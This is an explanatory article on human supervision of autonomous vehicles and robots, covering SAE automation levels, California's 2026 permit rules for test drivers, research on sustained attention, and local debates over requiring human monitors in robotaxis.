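# Human supervision of autonomous vehicles and robots: permit rules and the evidence on sustained attention

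## Who watches an autonomous machine, and what a permit allows

Human supervision of autonomous vehicles and robots means having a person watch a machine that drives itself, take over from it, or help it when it gets stuck. The person may sit in the driver's seat or work at a desk in another city. Many governments let companies run self-driving cars, trucks, delivery robots, drones or farm machines only if such a person is present or reachable. This requirement rests on the assumption that someone with little to do will notice a rare failure and act in time.

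Rules for road vehicles take much of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. It is a voluntary standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could), which differ in how they divide the work of driving between person and machine. That work includes steering, braking and accelerating, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

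At Level 2, a driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver does everything else. At Levels 3, 4 and 5, an automated driving system does all the driving while it is switched on. If the system cannot continue, a Level 3 system may need a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to safety by itself.

The rules also refer throughout to a system's operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a system for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has such limits. Another recurring term is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may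 park on the shoulder or stop in the lane.

### One car under four arrangements

A car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway covers about 28 metres every second. If a ladder has fallen into its lane, the car's software might not recognise it.

Suppose first that the car has a Level 2 driver assistance system and its owner is at the wheel as a supervising driver. The system steers and holds the speed, but it has only a limited ability to detect objects and react to them, so the driver must still see the ladder. The driver must also notice if the system has drifted, braked for no reason or switched itself off. The time available to react depends on the situation on the road, and a driver who looks up two seconds late has already travelled 56 metres. SAE International describes the driver's role as performing the entire driving task "immediately" whenever necessary, and a failure need not come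 with a warning. In one of its examples, for a simpler Level 1 steering feature, a camera fails and the feature disengages at the same moment as a message appears on the console.

A prototype Level 4 system in the same car would do all the driving, with a trained employee of the developer in the driver's seat. Its designers built it to recognise hazards like the ladder, but they do not yet know how often it fails, so the test driver has to watch the road as closely as if the system did not exist. *Order to Adopt*, the text of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, defines a test driver as someone who monitors the driving environment, supervises the vehicle and the system, and can take over "immediately". Like the car owner, the test driver is allowed no delay. SAE International insists that a test driver does not turn a Level 4 system into a Level 2 system, because the level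 reflects what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. That is a sensible way to classify equipment, but the test driver still has to catch whatever the software misses and, if the prototype is good, may go a very long time without catching anything.

In the third arrangement, the car has a finished Level 3 system, and the person in the driver's seat is a fallback user, who need not watch the road. The system must detect the ladder. It must also detect when it is about to leave its operational design domain or when one of its parts has failed, and then issue a request to intervene. SAE International says the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, but gives no exact figure. At this speed, the car would travel about 140 metres in five seconds.

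The fallback user must also react to obvious failures without a request to take over. For example, if a front tyre bursts, the user should feel the car pull to one side and take over, but the user isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. If the user doesn't respond to a request, some cars will brake to a stop in their lane, but SAE International treats this as an optional vehicle feature, separate from the Level 3 system's own functions.

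These definitions leave a gap. If the software fails to detect both the ladder and its own error, it sends no request to take over. The fallback user is not watching and has no duty to, so no person is responsible for noticing the failure. Safety then depends on the manufacturer having made such failures rare enough.

A car with a Level 4 system can drive with nobody in the driver's seat, and any people on board are passengers. If a component fails, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without help, for instance by switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and summoning assistance. A remote assistant is available for situations the system cannot resolve. For example, the system detects an object that looks too large to drive over and stops the car. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag, and instructs the system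 to proceed. SAE International sets no response time for the assistant, since the car should already be safe while it waits. This is only partly true on a motorway, because a car stopped in a live lane endangers the traffic behind it.

Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car from elsewhere in real time and must watch throughout. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two roles by how the vehicle's software uses the person's input. The person is assisting if the software treats the input as information for perceiving or planning and still does the driving, but is driving if the input goes straight to the controllers that move the car. Someone using a steering wheel at a desk could therefore still be assisting, because the software could treat a turn of the wheel as a hint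 about which way to go around an obstacle.

Shi and colleagues also describe a case in which an assistant must start monitoring the car continuously. This happens when the assistant tells the car to enter an area that its own software had rejected. The car may then be outside its operational design domain, and it can no longer reliably avoid collisions there. In the bag example, an assistant who has misjudged the bag may be the only person able to notice the mistake.

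All of these roles describe what a person is supposed to do. Under SAE International's definitions, people keep their role even when they fail to perform it, as when a driver neglects the road or a fallback user improperly falls asleep. The manufacturer assigns the level, and no test or set of tests can conclusively verify it. A Level 2 or Level 3 label is therefore not evidence that people can perform the role it requires.

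### Three duties inside one word

People use "supervision" for at least three different obligations, and a good deal of confusion in public argument comes from sliding between them.

Continuous supervision means watching the machine and its surroundings the whole time it operates, ready to intervene at once. Supervising drivers, test drivers and remote drivers all have this duty. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." SAE International accepts that a person can monitor the road adequately while glancing at signs or adjusting the heating, as ordinary drivers do. The definitions don't specify how long a glance can be before monitoring becomes inadequate, which is a question for experiments.

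Another duty is to respond when asked. SAE International calls the necessary state of mind receptivity, and gives the example of a person who leaves a building on hearing a fire alarm without having monitored the alarm beforehand. The fallback user and the remote assistant both have this duty. It is in one sense easier than watching, but someone who has been reading has to work out where the other cars are and what has gone wrong before doing anything useful. German law gives this duty to the remote "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle. According to Shi and colleagues, the supervisor, despite the title, generally need not monitor the vehicle continuously but must act whenever its system requests support.

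The remaining duty is to answer for the machine legally, which means receiving the ticket, paying the damages or losing the licence. The person watching the machine need not hold this duty. SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal and warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may mean something else in a statute. In California the legal duty falls heavily on the company. A manufacturer must show that it can pay judgments of five million dollars before it tests on public roads, and when a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode, the police address the notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that this holds even when there is no human driver in the vehicle. The California DMV also requires test drivers to obey the Vehicle Code, whether they are driving or the system is.

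A law can make a person liable for every failure of a machine even though that person may be unable to notice the failures in time. Legal responsibility is therefore not evidence of effective supervision, and assigning it may not improve safety.

### Permits and type approval

A permit is an authority's permission for a particular company to carry out a particular activity on public roads. A company that holds one kind of permit does not necessarily hold the next. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists three ascending steps in California: testing with a safety driver behind the wheel, testing with no driver, and full deployment outside a testing programme.

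The California DMV forbids manufacturers to charge the public for rides in test vehicles. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change under the 2026 rules, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A news report that a company "has a permit" could therefore mean that its engineers may test a car with their hands near the wheel, or that members of the public may hail a car with no one in it.

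A testing permit in California lasts two years, and the department can suspend or revoke it. The application identifies each vehicle, including the version of its driving software. For testing with a driver, the company must also name each test driver.

Under type approval, which the European Union and many other places use, an authority examines a vehicle design before anyone may sell it, and the approval covers every vehicle built to that design, whoever buys it. The United States has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. California's permits are separate from this certification. An applicant for driverless testing must certify that its vehicles comply with the federal standards or have an exemption from them, and the permit does not replace any other licence the operation may need.

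Type approval covers equipment, so an authority can use it to require a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive and issues warnings. Approving a design does not let the authority decide who will sit in the seat, how well they have been trained or how long they have been awake, but a permit can set conditions on all three.

California requires permits only for systems at Levels 3 to 5, so the owner of a car with a Level 2 system needs only an ordinary driving licence. A company's test driver must complete a training programme and have an acceptable driving record, while the car owner, who has the same duty to watch the system and as little time to react, can start using it on the day the car is delivered. The manufacturer assigns the level, but the California DMV may also consider demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media coverage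 when it decides whether a vehicle falls under the rules.

The levels also limit what a company can ask of its remote staff. SAE International allows for a Level 3 vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat and a fallback user who takes over remotely by wireless link. But for driverless testing, California requires the manufacturer to certify that the system is Level 4 or 5, so the car must be able to stop safely even if no remote operator responds.

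### Minutes, hours and months

Attention can fail on three time scales, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A person who monitors for rare signals tends to miss more of them, or respond more slowly, as the task goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It can set in within minutes during a single drive, even when the person is rested and well-meaning.

Over a working day, the familiar problem is fatigue, which transport regulators have long experience with. The California DMV applies truckers' existing hours-of-service limits to the test drivers and remote drivers of heavy autonomous trucks, and any company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue. Fatigue from long hours of supervision matters a great deal for someone on an eight-hour testing shift, but hardly matters for a driver supervising a car on a half-hour commute.

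Over weeks or months of use, people learn what to expect from a machine. Someone who has watched it handle the same junction two hundred times has good reason to expect it to do so again, and may check it less, which is known as automation complacency. Complacency gets worse as the machine gets better, because a machine that fails only once a year does not keep its supervisor alert. SAE International lists over-reliance through complacency among the misuses that driver monitoring is meant to counter, and considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3.

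An experiment that puts volunteers in a simulator for forty minutes can measure the first of these effects and perhaps a little of the second, but not how the same people would behave after half a year with the car. Rest breaks have a similar limit. Relieving test drivers every two hours addresses tiredness, but those drivers may still look at the road less in their sixth month than in their first.

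## The reasons regulators and legislators give for requiring a human supervisor

Governments give five main reasons for keeping a person with an autonomous vehicle. The person might catch the failures of unproven technology, help gather evidence about it, be held responsible under traffic law, deal with police and emergencies, or keep a driving job. These aims require very different levels of attention. Catching failures requires someone who can watch for hours and then react within a second or two, while protecting a job only requires employing someone. Evidence that people are bad at watching machines is therefore a strong objection to some supervision laws but hardly any objection to others, even when the laws use the same words.

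### Catching failures and gathering evidence

California agencies must publish their reasons when they adopt a regulation. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes test drivers as critical to safe operation "during the initial testing phase". This reason assumes more about human attention than any other, because it depends on test drivers supervising continuously so that they are paying attention whenever the software fails.

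The department relied on this assumption in its handling of Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing, one of the company's test cars hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system switching itself off. Federal investigators found that a trivial rounding discrepancy could trigger a false location error in the car's diagnostic software. The department took away the company's permit, then gave it back by late 2022 on condition that the company use a safety driver. A driver already watching the road with hands near the wheel could perhaps have steered clear in 2.5 seconds, but one looking elsewhere would have spent much of that time working out what had happened.

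The 2026 rules gave the department a standing power to order a company to put a test driver or support person back in its vehicles, or to reduce its fleet, hours or area of operation. Previously, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do.

Under the same rules, the supervised period is also a way of collecting evidence. A company must now drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can test an ordinary car without one. The requirement is 500,000 miles for a heavy truck, including 100,000 in California, and 10,000 miles for a vehicle that stays below 25 mph.

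If a vehicle covers *n* miles without a particular kind of failure, and such failures occur at random at a constant rate, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. A clean record over the required 50,000 miles therefore rules out failures more frequent than about one in 17,000 miles. For the truck, the limit is about one in 167,000. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year in a little over three trillion miles of driving, or roughly one death per 80 million miles. The required miles can expose common faults, but they are far too few to show that a vehicle kills fewer people than human drivers do. The department also asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

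The evidence also depends on the supervisor. Until 2026, companies testing in California had to report each disengagement, meaning each time the autonomous mode switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required a person to take over. Officials dropped these reports because they included precautionary and routine interventions and so "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over because the system has malfunctioned. If the driver misses a malfunction and the car doesn't hit anything, there is no takeover to report.

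An attentive driver can also distort the record. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites researcher Jack Stilgoe's warning that human workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. For example, a test driver who always brakes early at a junction the car handles badly may prevent the failure that engineers need to see.

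Sensors can record the data for other reports whatever the test driver is doing, so only some of the evidence depends on human attention. For example, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, companies must report any braking harder than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second.

### A driver whom the law can hold responsible

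Traffic law developed around human drivers. Minnesota's rules of the road are generally written for a driver who is in the car and can take responsibility after a crash or a police stop, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). If nobody is in the car, it is unclear who is accountable.

Two road traffic treaties require every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. They are the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic (Article 8), to which the United States is a party, and the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined. The requirements were written with carts as well as cars in mind, and the same articles cover people guiding animals. Being able to control a vehicle is not quite the same as paying attention to it, although the Vienna Convention also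 requires drivers to keep other activities to a minimum.

The countries in the Vienna Convention have since relaxed its requirement for a driver. Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, an automated driving system can satisfy the requirement if it complies with the technical rules and traffic legislation of the country where it operates. The Geneva Convention has not stopped American states from allowing cars with nobody inside. The treaties are therefore a weaker reason to require a human supervisor than they were ten years ago.

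A better reason is that companies are hard to punish. A human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and eventually loses their licence. The California State Assembly paper notes that the notices of noncompliance California police issue to manufacturers carry no set penalties, and that it is unclear what the department will do with them. It also notes that the manufacturer itself passes each notice to the department, within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it as urgent. The police don't have to send the department a copy, so it may be hard for anyone to check that the manufacturer passed the notice on.

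A legislator could reasonably want a licensed person in the car for this reason, even if that person watched poorly, because the police can ticket an inattentive driver as easily as an attentive one. Attention matters only if the ticket is meant to deter. A fine may persuade someone to put down a phone, but it can do little about involuntary lapses. A legislature could also address the weakness directly by setting penalties for companies.

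### Police instructions, blackouts and emergencies

Backers of the Minneapolis ordinance described below argued that a fully driverless vehicle has no human available to step in during an emergency, according to FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis*. They had in mind situations like the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which knocked out traffic signals. Robotaxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself.

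A person in the driver's seat could have driven each stalled car to the kerb. This takes much less attention than catching software failures. The person has to be awake and able to drive, but the car has already stopped, and a police officer can almost always get their attention by knocking on the window.

Some emergencies are harder for a supervisor to catch. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* lists cases in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and drove through the middle of a police stop. The cars were moving normally, so a supervisor would have had to notice the mistake unprompted, as a test driver must. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet. The collision would have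 alerted a person on board, who might have kept the car still.

California has tried to ensure that someone can respond without putting a person in the car. A 2024 law, AB 1777, requires companies to give emergency officials a dedicated phone line and a way to talk to remote staff through the vehicle. Since July 2026, staff who understand the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. If they do so reliably, emergencies are a much weaker reason to require a person on board. The blackout was a severe test of remote help because so many cars needed it at once and a remote centre has limited staff.

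### Driving jobs and the proposed laws

Legislators who want a person in every vehicle often say they want to protect jobs. The Minneapolis ordinance was named "Workers Drive Minneapolis". This reason applies whether or not the supervisor watches the road, since the wage is the same either way.

California nearly passed such a law in 2023. Assembly Bill 316 would have barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from operating without a "human safety operator physically present", as quoted in Land Line's *California governor vetoes autonomous trucks restriction*. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, campaigned for it. Supporters also cited safety, including Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, who told 404 Media that large trucks need a driver in storms and other hazardous conditions, just as planes need pilots. The Assembly approved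 the bill 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September 2023. In his veto message, quoted in Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*, he called it "unnecessary" because existing law already let the DMV create suitable rules. This argument is about who should decide and leaves open whether a truck is safe without a driver. Newsom referred the question of jobs to the state's labour agency.

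The bill would have prevented the state from considering driverless permits for heavy trucks until 2029, however well the trucks performed. In April 2026 the department instead allowed driverless heavy trucks on the roads once a company has completed the required testing (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Before deployment, a company must complete 500,000 miles with a driver and then another 500,000 without one. Requiring mileage makes more sense than setting a date if the purpose is to learn whether the trucks are safe, but a date makes more sense if it is to give truck drivers time to find other work.

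In Boston, Councillors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy sponsored an ordinance that went to committee in August 2025. It would have barred driverless cars until the city had studied their effects on rideshare drivers' employment and set up a permit system. Even then, each car would have needed a human safety operator on board who could intervene, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). Santana described the purpose as protecting jobs from a "robotaxi takeover", according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The committee's chair said in October 2025 that the proposal needed more work before a vote (Claims Journal, 2025), and the council does not appear to have voted on it since. The campaign has spread to neighbouring Cambridge, where drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in October 2026 (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against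 Waymo*, 2026).

The Minnesota legislature considered rival bills on autonomous vehicles in 2026. Representative Samantha Sencer-Mura proposed an advisory board, a state permit system, and a human operator in each vehicle while policy was still developing. Her bill failed in March on a 7–7 vote in the House transport committee (KAXE, *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee*, 2026). An industry-backed bill from Representative Jon Koznick to permit driverless vehicles had already failed to leave committee. Koznick had offered concessions to labour, including a ban on large commercial trucks without a driver (Axios, *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol*). The legislature adjourned without agreeing on a framework. One obstacle was disagreement over whether state law should stop cities from adding their own rules.

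Minneapolis then tried to act alone. A proposal heard in September 2026 would have required every robotaxi company to obtain a city licence and, from October 2027, put a paid "human monitor" behind the wheel. MPR News quotes its leading sponsor, Robin Wonsley, calling it "very basic protection" while the city worked on a fuller framework. The council passed the ordinance 7–6 on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. An override attempt on 15 October failed 7–5, with nine votes needed. The ordinance's backers have promised to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The council in neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study instead.

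According to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), the Minneapolis ordinance required that the monitor hold a driving licence, have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and receive minimum pay. These conditions would create a job and put someone on hand to move a stalled car, but they would do little to keep the monitor watching the road in the fourth hour of a shift. A city that wanted monitors mainly to catch software failures would have reason to regulate their training and working hours as well.

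### The argument that monitors keep safer cars off the road

Waymo called the Minneapolis proposal "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". Its business depends on not paying a driver, and according to FOX 9 its rides already tend to cost more than comparable Uber or Lyft trips, even in cities that let its cars run without a driver. Adding a driver's wage would probably make the service uneconomic. Frey made the same objection in his veto letter, calling the ordinance a "backdoor ban".

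If that is right, the rule would replace driverless cars with cars that people drive, and developers argue that this would lead to more deaths. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles without a human operator, and the company reported 92 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. These are the company's own figures, but they cover a long record. Frey also cited benefits unrelated to crashes. Disabled people had testified that rideshare drivers cancelled on them because of a wheelchair or service animal, and others worried about assaults by drivers.

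The argument depends heavily on the claim about cost. Waymo compares unsupervised robotaxis with ordinary human drivers, which doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer without a monitor than with one. If a company could afford monitors and kept operating, only people who avoid riding with a stranger would lose the safety benefit, and everyone else might be slightly safer. If the company couldn't afford them, it would stay out of the city, and the crash rate there would remain that of human drivers.

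Unions and councillors have several replies, some of which concern the safety record. Sencer-Mura pointed to a Waymo car that stopped in oncoming traffic in Arizona, and to the San Francisco blackout. MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives* (2026) reports that supporters of local rules also note that much of Waymo's experience comes from warm cities, while Minneapolis has icy junctions and snow-covered roads. The difference in climate is a good reason to test the cars with people on board through a Minnesota winter, as Waymo has been doing, but a weaker reason to keep a monitor in every car once those tests are complete.

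Other replies concern jobs and disabled passengers rather than Waymo's safety record. Tom Mari, president of a Boston-area Teamsters branch, accused Waymo of trying "to make trillions of dollars by eliminating jobs". Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance said it would protect more than 10,000 local drivers. A disability advocate told Minnesota legislators not to use disabled people "as a shield" for a technology company, and a rideshare driver described helping passengers with wheelchairs into his car. Crash statistics can't answer these objections, because a perfectly safe robotaxi could still put drivers out of work. A de facto ban would even serve the purpose by keeping existing drivers employed. But if Waymo's figures hold up in Minneapolis, people who make the employment argument have to justify the extra crashes, and it would be more honest to argue for that trade-off openly than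 to present the human monitor as a safety measure.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who sits in the car for legal or employment reasons may be blamed for failures they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the moral and legal blame for an accident, but this protects the system and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

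Blame can fall on the human supervisor without anyone intending it. Engineers decide what the software can recognise, managers decide how long shifts last, and the software makes nearly every driving decision. Control is spread across all of them, but the person at the wheel is easy to identify and was within reach of the brake. Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems that had confused them. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the test driver but not the company.

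The Minneapolis monitor could easily have become a moral crumple zone. Suppose the robotaxi had passed a stopped school bus in the third hour of a quiet shift. The monitor would have been easy to blame because they had a licence and immediate access to the brakes, even if nobody could have stayed alert enough to react. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly argue that owners of cars with Level 2 systems remain legally and morally responsible for the car's behaviour but lack the information, training and control they would need to manage its failures.

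Elish's argument concerns blame, and a law can decide who bears the blame separately from who sits in the car. California already sends the manufacturer notices of a driverless car's traffic violations, and a state could do the same for a car with a monitor on board. The monitor would then add protection without becoming a scapegoat. Even if a monitor caught only half of a prototype's dangerous errors, pedestrians would have good reason to want one there. The argument also doesn't excuse a supervisor who could have watched but chose to do something else.

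Rachum-Twaig and Perl, two legal scholars whose work Mukherjee and colleagues describe, propose a middle course. The human driver of a semi-autonomous vehicle would have the legal role of "supervisor", with liability that depends on whether the system supplied adequate alerts and information about the road and its own condition. A supervisor could be liable for ignoring a clear warning, but not if the system gave none. If the software never recognised the ladder in its lane, for instance, it would have given no warning, and the company would bear the loss.

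Moving liability to the company seems fair to the supervisor, but it doesn't help the car avoid the ladder. How much safety the supervisor adds still depends on how often a person notices a hazard that the software has missed. If that almost never happens, the change in liability doesn't make the road any safer.

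## Rules for people inside the vehicle

Regulators can try to make a supervisor more likely to notice a hazard by restricting who sits in the driver's seat, specifying what that person must watch, requiring the car to check that they are watching, and limiting their hours. California's testing rules contain detailed requirements for who may sit in the seat but very few for checking their attention. United Nations vehicle regulations instead leave the choice of driver to ordinary licensing law and require the car to monitor whoever is driving.

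### California's permit stages

Companies must take California's three permit steps in order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the rules on 28 April.

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must first test its vehicles away from public roads, in controlled conditions that simulate each operational design domain as closely as practicable. Once it has reasonably concluded that the vehicles are safe to operate in those domains, it can apply for a permit to test with a driver. The $3,600 fee covers up to ten vehicles and twenty test drivers.

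Removing the driver requires another permit, and the company must first complete 50,000 supervised miles for ordinary cars or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The miles must cover the whole operational design domain, so a company that wants to run empty cars in a city centre could not drive them all on a quiet freeway. At an average of 25 mph in city traffic, 50,000 miles would take about 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. Ten cars, each driven one shift a day, could finish in five working weeks. Trucks averaging 50 mph would need about 10,000 hours of supervised driving.

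A company may have to put test drivers back in its driverless test vehicles before expanding where or how fast they drive. It needs 25,000 supervised miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, to test in a new area, on a new type of road, or at speeds more than 15 mph higher. This makes sense because new conditions can expose faults that didn't appear in the old ones.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers deployment, the last step. The testing it requires depends on whether the finished vehicle needs a person in the driver's seat. A Level 3 car does, so its manufacturer can apply after 50,000 miles with test drivers, without driverless testing. A Level 4 car that works without a driver needs 50,000 driverless miles in addition to the 50,000 with test drivers. Heavy trucks must complete both testing stages, even if they need a driver. Because driverless testing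 is open only to Levels 4 and 5, a Level 3 heavy truck appears to have no way to qualify for deployment.

The person in the seat of a Level 3 car is a test driver during testing but a fallback user after the sale. The supervised miles can therefore show how often the system fails but not how well an owner takes over. The manufacturer must give owners an education plan and have them accept an agreement before first use. The agreement certifies that they understand all of the system's capabilities and restrictions, even though they haven't yet used it.

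At every stage, the company also describes its safety case to the California DMV. The core elements include the system's design and testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and the response to crashes. The company describes its evidence but doesn't have to submit all of it because, according to the DMV, the material may be extensive and highly technical. The DMV may consult outside experts.

No element specifically requires a company to explain how it keeps test drivers alert, although during testing with a driver, that person is the main protection against software failures. A company could explain this under the general heading of operational safety. Another element covers interactions between people and the machine that affect safety, but the only example given is the interface the car uses to communicate. The element on misuse doesn't apply to testing with a driver.

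Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that in August 2026 Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test heavy autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed. Both companies must begin with a test driver.

### The "or" in the test driver's duty

Section 227.32(a) of the testing rules requires a test driver either to have "situational awareness" of the system and the vehicle in relation to their surroundings or to be "actively monitoring the vehicle's operations and capable of taking over immediate physical control".

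The sentence is ambiguous. If the requirement to be able to take over applies only to active monitoring, a test driver who has situational awareness wouldn't need to be able to take over. If it applies to both, every test driver must be able to take over, but situational awareness would still be enough in place of active monitoring.

Situational awareness and monitoring do not always occur together. Psychologists use "situational awareness" to mean perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A test driver who checked the road a moment ago and is now typing a note about the software may keep that understanding for a second or two without monitoring anything. Another driver, after three uneventful hours, may look straight ahead and still not notice a pedestrian. Either driver could claim to meet part of the rule.

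The definition of a test driver in section 227.02(i) joins monitoring, supervision and the ability to take over immediately with "and". Section 227.32 applies to test drivers as the rules define them, so the "or" in that section probably doesn't release anyone from monitoring. The California DMV revised the definition during drafting to make these tasks clearer. Its explanation lists three things to monitor: events around the vehicle, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the automated driving system reacts to the road.

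However, the definition concerns what the company *expects* of the driver. A test driver watching a video is still expected to monitor the road, and so still fits that part of the definition. Section 227.32(a) covers the driver's actual attention, so its loose wording is unfortunate. Replacing "or" with "and" would remove the doubt.

Proving that a driver had stopped paying attention would be harder than fixing the wording of the rules. The testing rules set no maximum time for looking away and do not require a camera pointed at the driver. Every test vehicle must store at least 30 seconds of data from the automated driving system's sensors before a collision, but the data does not have to show what the driver was doing. The department can suspend a permit if an employee's conduct creates an unreasonable risk, but it has no routine way to find out whether a driver has stopped watching.

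### Licences, training and working hours

California screens test drivers mainly by their past driving. Each must have held a valid licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years also disqualifies a driver. The company enrols every test driver in a state programme that notifies employers about changes to a driving record, and must immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies. Test drivers of heavy trucks also need the right class of licence and must join a drug and alcohol testing programme.

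Training must include time behind the wheel with an experienced driver, who explains what the system can and cannot do. It also covers defensive driving, including practice at recovering from hazardous situations, which helps only once the driver has noticed the hazard. The company must match a driver's experience to the maturity of the technology, so a novice should not supervise an early prototype. The rules set no minimum number of hours and do not mention boredom or complacency.

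The hours-of-service limits for test drivers of heavy trucks depend on whether the freight crosses state lines. If it does, federal rules allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period, after 10 hours off duty, with a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving. For trips within the state, California allows 12 hours of driving and none after the sixteenth hour on duty. These limits prevent the longest shifts, but regulators set them for people who steer and brake throughout the day and didn't base them on how long someone can monitor an automated truck.

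The testing rules set no such limit for ordinary cars. They require a plan to manage fatigue for remote drivers, but not for the person inside a test vehicle. California employment law gives most hourly workers breaks and overtime pay, which makes very long shifts more expensive but doesn't cap them.

General traffic law may still limit test drivers' hours. Section 21702 of the California Vehicle Code forbids anyone to drive for more than 10 hours within a 15-hour period in a vehicle "designed or used" to carry people for compensation. A robotaxi under test is arguably designed for that purpose, even though the company can't yet charge for rides, and test drivers must obey the Vehicle Code in autonomous mode too. But a company could argue that a person who only watches isn't driving. Even if the limit applies, 10 hours is a very long time to watch for rare failures.

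### How classification decides which permit Tesla needs

None of the test-driver rules apply to the people who drive for Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, although they also sit in the driver's seat and watch software drive. Tesla launched the service in July 2025 and called it a "robotaxi". According to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026), the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises the service, describes it as a chauffeur service whose human drivers use driver assistance software. Tesla says in a filing to the CPUC that it tells customers their ride will use a Level 2 system, "FSD (Supervised)".

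Tesla's service runs on a charter-party permit, the kind a limousine company holds, and needs no autonomous vehicle permit from the DMV because of how Tesla classifies its software. If Tesla classified the same software as a Level 4 prototype, it would have to use certified test drivers, report when they took over after a malfunction, and stop charging passengers. The classification depends on the system's level, whether or not a person is watching it.

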